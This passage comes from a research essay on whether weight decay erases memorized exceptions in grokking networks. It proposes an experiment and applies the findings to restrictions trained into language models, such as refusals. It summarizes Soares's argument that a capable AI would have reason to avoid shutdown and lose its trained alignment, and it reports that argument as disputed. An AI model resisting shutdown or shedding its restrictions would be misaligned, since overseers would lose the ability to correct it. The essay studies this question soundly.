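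Passing this check doesn't guarantee that two measures will agree. Kaleem found that after some forgetting methods, linear probes (simple classifiers used to detect a fact from a model's internal activity) detected no more than in a model that had never learned the facts, yet the model relearned them much faster than that one learned them. Weight decay can also make linear probes misleading. In Xu's parentheses network, the share of the variation in nesting depth that a linear probe could recover fell from 0.99 without decay to 0.71 at λ = 2. A small nonlinear probe recovered 0.99 at every decay strength, so the information was still there in a different form.

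### What three accounts predict

Three accounts of weight decay give different predictions for exceptions that stay in training.

The simplest reading of the cleanup story is that decay removes all memorization once the Fourier circuit is complete. Nanda and colleagues did not go that far, since their labels were all correct. A second account is that decay removes only weight that isn't needed to keep the training loss low. Muşat's theorem supports this account for very weak decay, and Sager and colleagues' measurements of weight in unused directions also support it. A third account, which extends the circuit efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues, is that an exception survives if memorizing it lowers the loss enough to justify the weight it needs, so the exceptions that need the most weight should go first.

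| Copies | Cleanup removes all memorization | Decay spares what the loss defends | Survival depends on storage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions kept, λ = 0 | survive | survive | survive |
| Exceptions kept, λ = 1 | scattered ones lost, patterned ones lost unless part of the rule circuit | all survive | each form survives if λ is below its own threshold |
| Exceptions kept, λ rising | nothing left to lose | exceptions last about as long as ordinary training answers | scattered ones lost first, cheaper forms later |
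| Exceptions dropped, λ = 1 | lost | lost, except where ordinary pairs need the same weights | lost |
| Exceptions dropped, λ = 0 | survive, apart from overwriting | survive, apart from overwriting | survive, apart from overwriting |

The results for the copies still trained on their exceptions therefore distinguish between the accounts. If these copies forget their scattered exceptions at λ = 1 but remember them at λ = 0, cleanup erases memorization that training still rewards. The experiments with wrong labels make this unlikely at ordinary strengths of weight decay, but none of them tracked so few exceptions through cleanup.

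If all forms survive at λ = 1, the copy with rising decay matters most. Suppose the scattered exceptions fail at λ = 2, the input-based restriction at λ = 4, and ordinary training answers at λ = 6. That order would favour the explanation that exceptions survive longer when they take less weight to store. The weight measurements allow a further check, because the forms that fail first should also be the ones that needed the most extra weight. If they aren't, something else decides which exceptions survive. The output-based restriction may not need the least extra weight here, since the network has to combine the sum with the end symbol, so its extra weight needs measuring too.

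The dropped copies can't distinguish between the accounts, but they can show whether decay erases the exceptions. If the exceptions disappear at λ = 1 and persist at λ = 0, decay is erasing them. If they disappear just as fast without decay, training on the other pairs has overwritten them. The copies with λ = 0.3 provide a check on the speed of forgetting. After 20,000 steps they have undergone as much total decay as the λ = 1 copies after 6,000, enough to shrink an unsupported weight to 0.25% of its size. If decay alone is responsible, accuracy on the exceptions should be about the same at those two points.

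All three accounts predict that the network will stop giving the old answers to relabelled exceptions, with or without weight decay. These exceptions are useful for the relearning test because copies of the network trained without decay should have overridden the old answers but kept traces of them, while copies trained with decay should have lost the traces too.

### Confounds

#### Exceptions can delay the rule

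Networks trained with many wrong labels learn the rule later or need more data. The delay should be small with 34 exceptions, but it could differ between the three forms. Choosing the copy point by the network's state rather than by epoch removes most of this problem, but a network with a longer delay will still have spent more time under weight decay before the copy. The experimenter should therefore report the delay for each form and check whether slower networks reach the copy point with weaker exceptions.

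#### Strong decay destroys the rule too

If a network is losing everything, the loss of an exception is little evidence about memorization. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* found that a network without attention, trained by plain gradient descent, did best at a weight decay of λ = 0.001 and couldn't memorize its training set at 0.002. The paper's transformer, trained with AdamW, did best at λ = 5. The λ at which training fails can be close to the best one, and it depends on the network and the optimizer, so the test raises λ by 20% at a time instead of doubling it. At every stage, a lost exception counts only if the network still gets ordinary answers right.

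#### Switching decay off changes other things

A copy without decay still changes as it trains. Singh and colleagues saw the total size of the weights rise continuously in such networks. But training can stall once the computed loss reaches exactly zero, as Prieto and colleagues showed. In a stalled copy, an exception would survive because the weights had stopped changing. Computing the loss with 64-bit numbers delays the stall, and the experimenter should record the size of the gradient to see whether learning has stopped.

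#### Single runs mislead

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights on modular arithmetic many times. Changing only the number of CPU threads, which alters the order of additions and therefore the rounding, changed whether the model grokked for 49 of 300 seeds. Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds. Neither change detectably affected the overall share that grokked, because about as many seeds began to grok as stopped.

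Ootani's single runs suggested that using a graphics processor prevents grokking, along with two other striking effects, but all three disappeared with more seeds. Running every condition with at least ten seeds, comparing conditions seed by seed, and keeping the hardware and thread count fixed would guard against such false results.

### Seeds and decision rules

Ootani estimates that a rate measured with ten seeds has a margin of error of roughly 15 to 30 percentage points. Twenty seeds are a better minimum here. If a restriction survives in all 20, the 95% confidence interval for its survival rate starts at 84%, compared with 72% for ten out of ten. Each seed should determine how the pairs are split into training and test sets, which scattered exceptions are used, and the starting weights.

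The experimenter should write down these rules before the main runs, after trying the set-up on a few seeds that don't count:

1. A copy keeps a restriction if it gives the trained answer on at least 31 of the 34 exceptions at each of the last five evaluations. It loses the restriction if it does so on three or fewer. Anything else is a partial loss.
2. A loss is selective only if the copy still answers at least 99% of ordinary training pairs correctly and its restricted loss on ordinary unseen pairs is no higher than at the copy point.
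3. There are six main comparisons, each between λ = 1 and λ = 0: three forms, with exceptions kept and with exceptions dropped. An exact McNemar test decides each one, with a significance threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083.
4. Decay spares a form of restriction at λ = 1 only if at least 19 of 20 copies keep it.
5. A copy has deleted its exceptions only if both relearning speed and the score of the trained answer match the control's, and both measures can detect the network built to hide its exceptions.
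6. Networks that don't grok within 40,000 epochs, or that fail the conditions for copying, appear in the results as a separate group. Nobody replaces them with new seeds.

The McNemar test uses only the seeds whose two copies end differently and checks whether one direction is more common than chance would explain. If eight seeds lose the restriction with decay and keep it without, and none do the reverse, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 0.0078, just under the threshold. With three seeds, the probability is 0.25 even if all three go the same way, so three seeds are too few to reach the threshold.

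Experimenters should report a result that meets none of these conditions as inconclusive. Partial loss of the exceptions deserves particular attention, because a network that keeps 20 of 34 may be storing some exceptions with a much smaller weight norm than others.

### What existing studies have already done

Most parts of such a test already exist in separate studies. Doshi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained networks with wrong labels at different strengths of weight decay, but started a new run for each strength. Doshi and colleagues trained their transformers for 3,000 steps, with three seeds. In both studies, and in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, the wrong labels were random and stayed in the training data to the end. The exact solution by Farné and colleagues describes only the end state of training.

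Xu comes closest to the copied-network comparison. He continued training one grokked network at four decay strengths, but the task was nested parentheses and included no exceptions. Truong and colleagues changed decay during training on modular addition, but at the point of memorization, with correct labels and three seeds for each change. Varma and colleagues removed training pairs after a network had learned the rule, but all of those pairs followed the rule. Kaleem's checks on relearning used language models.

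As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have copied a network that held both the rule and its exceptions at the start of cleanup, or dropped the exceptions at that point. None appears to have compared scattered and patterned restrictions of equal size as weight decay increases.

A much smaller version of the experiment would fill the most important gap. It would use only the scattered exceptions and test four conditions, keeping or dropping the exceptions with λ = 1 or λ = 0. The original run covers one condition, and three copies of it cover the others. At 575-lab's speed, this would take less than an hour per seed, or about 18 hours for 20 seeds.

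## What does this imply for restrictions trained into language models?

Weight decay is unlikely to erase a restriction that a developer adds late in a language model's training, because developers use very little decay in the late stages and sometimes none. It is more likely to erase a restriction that the model learns early and that later training doesn't reinforce. Even then, training on new text probably causes much of the loss.

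### Soares's argument

The worry that models will lose their trained restrictions is older and broader than the question about weight decay. *A central AI alignment problem* (Nate Soares, 2022) argues that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend. Soares imagines a developer who trains a system to let its operators shut it down and to answer moral questions well. The system passes every test, but the restrictions fail after a "sharp left turn", Soares's term for the system's abilities extending far beyond the situations it was trained on.

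Soares gives two reasons. First, many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate reasoning, so training keeps leading back to them, but nothing comparable draws a system's goals towards those its developers prefer. Second, a capable system has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is, which works against its training to accept shutdown. Soares compares such restrictions to mistakes in arithmetic, which disappear once a person learns arithmetic properly.

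The comparison resembles inversion in modular addition, but the mechanism differs. In Soares's argument, which doesn't mention weight decay, a system's reasoning overrides the restriction. This could happen while all the weights that store the restriction stay intact. Weight decay could erase a restriction even from a network that only adds numbers and has no goals. Experiments on weight decay therefore can't settle whether Soares is right.

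The argument itself is also disputed. One reader asked why a system wouldn't learn accurate scientific reasoning well before it learned to pursue goals coherently. If it did, it could become more capable without resisting shutdown. A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, describes the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities, and attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much supervision AI systems will have.

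### Decay times in published recipes

The narrower claim about weight decay is easier to check because it depends on numbers that developers often publish. Under AdamW, a weight that training no longer supports shrinks to about 37% of its size in 1/(learning rate × λ) steps. This number of steps is the weight's decay time. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, which are typical for pretraining, it is about 33,000 steps. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, uses much lower learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and the same λ, a thousand steps shrink such a weight by only 0.1%.

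*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) give training settings for models with about a billion parameters. The table shows how fast an unused weight would shrink if the learning rate stayed at the listed value.

| Stage | Source | Learning rate | λ | Decay time (steps) | Lost in 10,000 steps |
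|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard grokking run | – | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 99.995% |
| Pretraining | *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 25,000 | 33% |
| Pretraining | *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 76,000 | 12% |
| Fine-tuning | *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 2.5 million | 0.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 100 million | 0.01% |
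| Fine-tuning | *The Finetuner's Fallacy* | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 100 billion | 0.00001% |

Some recipes use no decay in these stages. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was fine-tuned for 13,466 steps and trained on preferred and rejected answers for 2,905 steps, all with λ = 0. Longer fine-tuning can make decay more noticeable. The reasoning version of *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) was trained on 47.6 billion tokens in batches of a million, or about 47,600 steps, at a learning rate of 0.000025. If λ were 0.1 and the learning rate stayed constant, an unused weight would shrink by about 11% over that stage.

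Decay in these late stages also pulls every weight towards zero, not just those that encode the restriction, and it doesn't return them to the values they had before the developer added it. The new training examples can do far more damage, because a steady gradient moves a weight of 0.02 about 500 times as far at each step as decay with λ = 0.1 does. If a restriction fades during later fine-tuning, the developer should suspect the new examples first.

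### Restrictions learned during pretraining

Pretraining lasts long enough for weight decay to matter. The main pretraining stage in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* lasted 95,368 steps. If gradients stopped maintaining a weight at the start of that stage, decay would shrink it to about 28% of its original size by the end, and a circuit that multiplies three such weights would keep about 2% of its output. Decay is much stronger in the grokking run of Nanda and colleagues, where 14,000 steps would leave less than a millionth of an unused weight.

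Bordt and colleagues made similar calculations for larger models, accounting for how each model's learning rate changed during training. By the end of training, decay had removed almost all direct trace of the updates from the first 40% of training in the open model OLMo-7B. In Meta's Llama 3 405B, this was true of the first 10%, assuming λ = 0.1. Updates from late in pretraining last longer because decay slows as the learning rate falls. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), recent open mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each input, typically have a λ of around 0.1 and finish at about a tenth of their peak learning rate. Decay is then about a tenth as fast at the end as at the peak.

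In pretraining, keeping or dropping an exception is also more a matter of degree. Unlike a grokking network, a language model sees most texts only once or a few times, so retention depends mainly on how the gap between reminders compares with the decay time. If the decay time is 25,000 steps, an otherwise unused weight loses 4% between reminders 1,000 steps apart and 98% between reminders 100,000 steps apart. Bordt and colleagues found that models remembered repeated benchmark questions best when the repetitions were spread evenly through training, even better than when most came near the end. A developer who wants a model to keep an early restriction therefore has good reason to spread its examples evenly through training.

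### What decay does to memorized text

Large models forget specific material during ordinary training. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained OLMo-7B and showed it the questions from four benchmarks four times each, which raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more steps on ordinary text, 87% of that gain had disappeared. They didn't vary the strength of weight decay in this test, as they had with a smaller model, so we can't tell how much of the forgetting came from decay and how much from overwriting.

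Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tried to separate the causes by calculation. They took saved copies of Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, simulated a training step for each, and divided the resulting change in loss on a given text into parts due to the text itself, other training examples and weight decay. The memorized texts were passages that the finished model could continue word for word for 32 tokens. Of these, 32 had appeared more than five times in training and 32 had appeared five times or fewer.

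In the one-billion-parameter model, weight decay weakened memorization of frequently repeated texts throughout training, mainly in the lower layers. Other training examples weakened it too, so the model apparently needed the repetitions to restore what it kept losing. Decay had almost no effect on rare texts in the second half of training. Its effect on memorized texts also shrank as models grew, and in the largest models it slightly helped memorization on average. This fits the finding that, in modular addition, wider networks keep exceptions at decay strengths that make narrower networks lose them.

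The result for rare texts is less reassuring than it looks because Eichin and colleagues chose texts that the finished model still remembered, which excludes any rare text that weight decay had erased. They also lacked the optimizer's running averages, so they estimated one and left out the other.

A broader measure of memorization is the gap between a model's loss on its training text and its loss on new text. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that this gap narrowed steadily in one-billion-parameter models as they raised λ during pretraining. How much decay matters seems to depend on how often the data is repeated. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), removing decay helped a conventional one-billion-parameter model learn faster when it trained once on 96 billion tokens, but severely worsened loss on new text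 when a model of the same size trained 96 times on one billion tokens. Grokking experiments repeat their data thousands of times, so they are an extreme case of the conditions in which decay matters most.

### Does grokking happen during pretraining?

Nobody seems to have found a cleanup phase in a language model's pretraining, although researchers have found that some abilities appear later on unfamiliar examples than on familiar ones.

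Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten saved copies of OLMoE, a seven-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They conclude that the model as a whole doesn't grok, because it learns different data at different times. They do report "local" grokking, in which accuracy on a group of benchmark questions jumps after the loss on related training text levels off. However, they grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so each group's jump is partly a product of the grouping. They also fine-tuned every copy before testing it, which makes it harder to attribute the delay to pretraining.

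Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise that second objection and offer a cleaner test. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. For five kinds of grammar, they separated test sentences whose key phrase occurred word for word in the training text from the rest. In their main model, with 60 million parameters, accuracy reached 80% on the first group 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the second. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the delay. However, the two groups were not matched for word frequency, and phrases that occur in training probably contain more common words. A sixth kind of grammar showed no delay.

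These delays are short, and neither study shows that weight decay removed anything. The order of events also seems to differ from grokking. By step 10,000, the one-billion-parameter Pythia model could predict more than 80% of the tokens in the texts it would eventually memorize, and its grammar scores first plateaued at about the same time. Eichin and colleagues conclude that memorization and generalization emerge together.

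In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use "grokking" in a different sense, for a shift from memorizing to generalizing caused by a lack of capacity. Capacity was not what limited small restrictions in modular addition. They estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. When they trained models on increasingly large text datasets, the models memorized until this capacity was full, and beyond that point memorized less and generalized more. By this estimate, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens can store only about 0.002 bits per token, so it must discard nearly all the details of its training text even without weight decay.

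Grokking is easily disrupted even in modular arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues replaced each number's separate symbol with a random code of 14 binary digits, which made the examples harder to memorize. Training and test accuracy then rose together, with no delay between them. Song and Ye found that the range of model sizes that grok consistently narrows as the modulus grows. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in every one of its ten runs. A long delay between memorizing and generalizing may be unlikely in a task as large and varied as predicting text.

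### Isolated exceptions or general features?

Most restrictions that developers want cover a whole class of requests, including ones worded in ways that training didn't cover. A model that reliably declines all of these can't be relying on a list of memorized cases. Interpretability research broadly supports this, finding that many behaviours, including refusal, correspond to a few directions in a model's internal activity that many different inputs share.

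Such a restriction is closer to a patterned restriction in modular addition than to a scattered one, and it may have two parts. One part recognizes the kind of request. Ordinary text probably keeps this part in use, because a model needs to recognize dangerous or private subjects to predict text about them. The other part connects that recognition to a refusal. If later training contains no refusals, little in that training may maintain this connection. Over a long enough period, weight decay could then gradually weaken and remove it, while the model still recognized the requests.

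Other restrictions are isolated. A developer may train a model never to reveal a particular password, or correct a single failure with a few examples. These restrictions resemble the pair (100, 30) with the label 5, since nothing else in the training data implies the trained answer. A model can have both kinds of restriction, so testing its general refusals wouldn't show whether it had lost an isolated one.

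Decay may even help a model learn general restrictions. Han, Bordt and colleagues found that stronger decay in pretraining made it easier for a linear classifier to identify a text's topic and sentiment from a model's internal activity. Models pretrained this way also learned better from fine-tuning on 12 tasks, one of which taught safer answers. The best decay strength λ was usually above the common default of 0.1. The experiments didn't test how long models kept the safer answers, and a model that adapts more easily might also lose a restriction more easily.

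### How far does the small-network result carry over?

The best reason to apply the result to language models is that its mechanism doesn't depend on addition. AdamW shrinks a weight that no gradient supports in a network of any size, and a gradient can hold a weight in place on any task. Forgetting curves from language models agree at least in direction, since stronger decay makes forgetting faster. An isolated restriction that a model learns early in pretraining and never trains on again should therefore fade, as a dropped exception should in a small network.

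The case against the worry about cleanup is that developers train language models differently from the models in grokking experiments. The worry requires a model to learn the restriction before the general ability, but developers usually teach the general ability first. The restriction is also usually general, and later training stages use almost no weight decay. New text can overwrite a language model's old memories, whereas a fixed table of sums can't. Nor has anyone identified a point in pretraining when a completed general circuit makes a large store of memorized answers redundant all at once.

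The second case is stronger for most restrictions in current use. The distinction that carries over best from small networks is between restrictions that training continues to support and those it no longer supports. The decay strengths at which small networks lose their exceptions vary too widely among those networks to apply to language models. The small-network result would become more relevant if developers put restrictions into early pretraining data and then trained for hundreds of thousands of steps on other text. Developers could test whether decay erases such restrictions by training copies of an early checkpoint with and without it and comparing the results.
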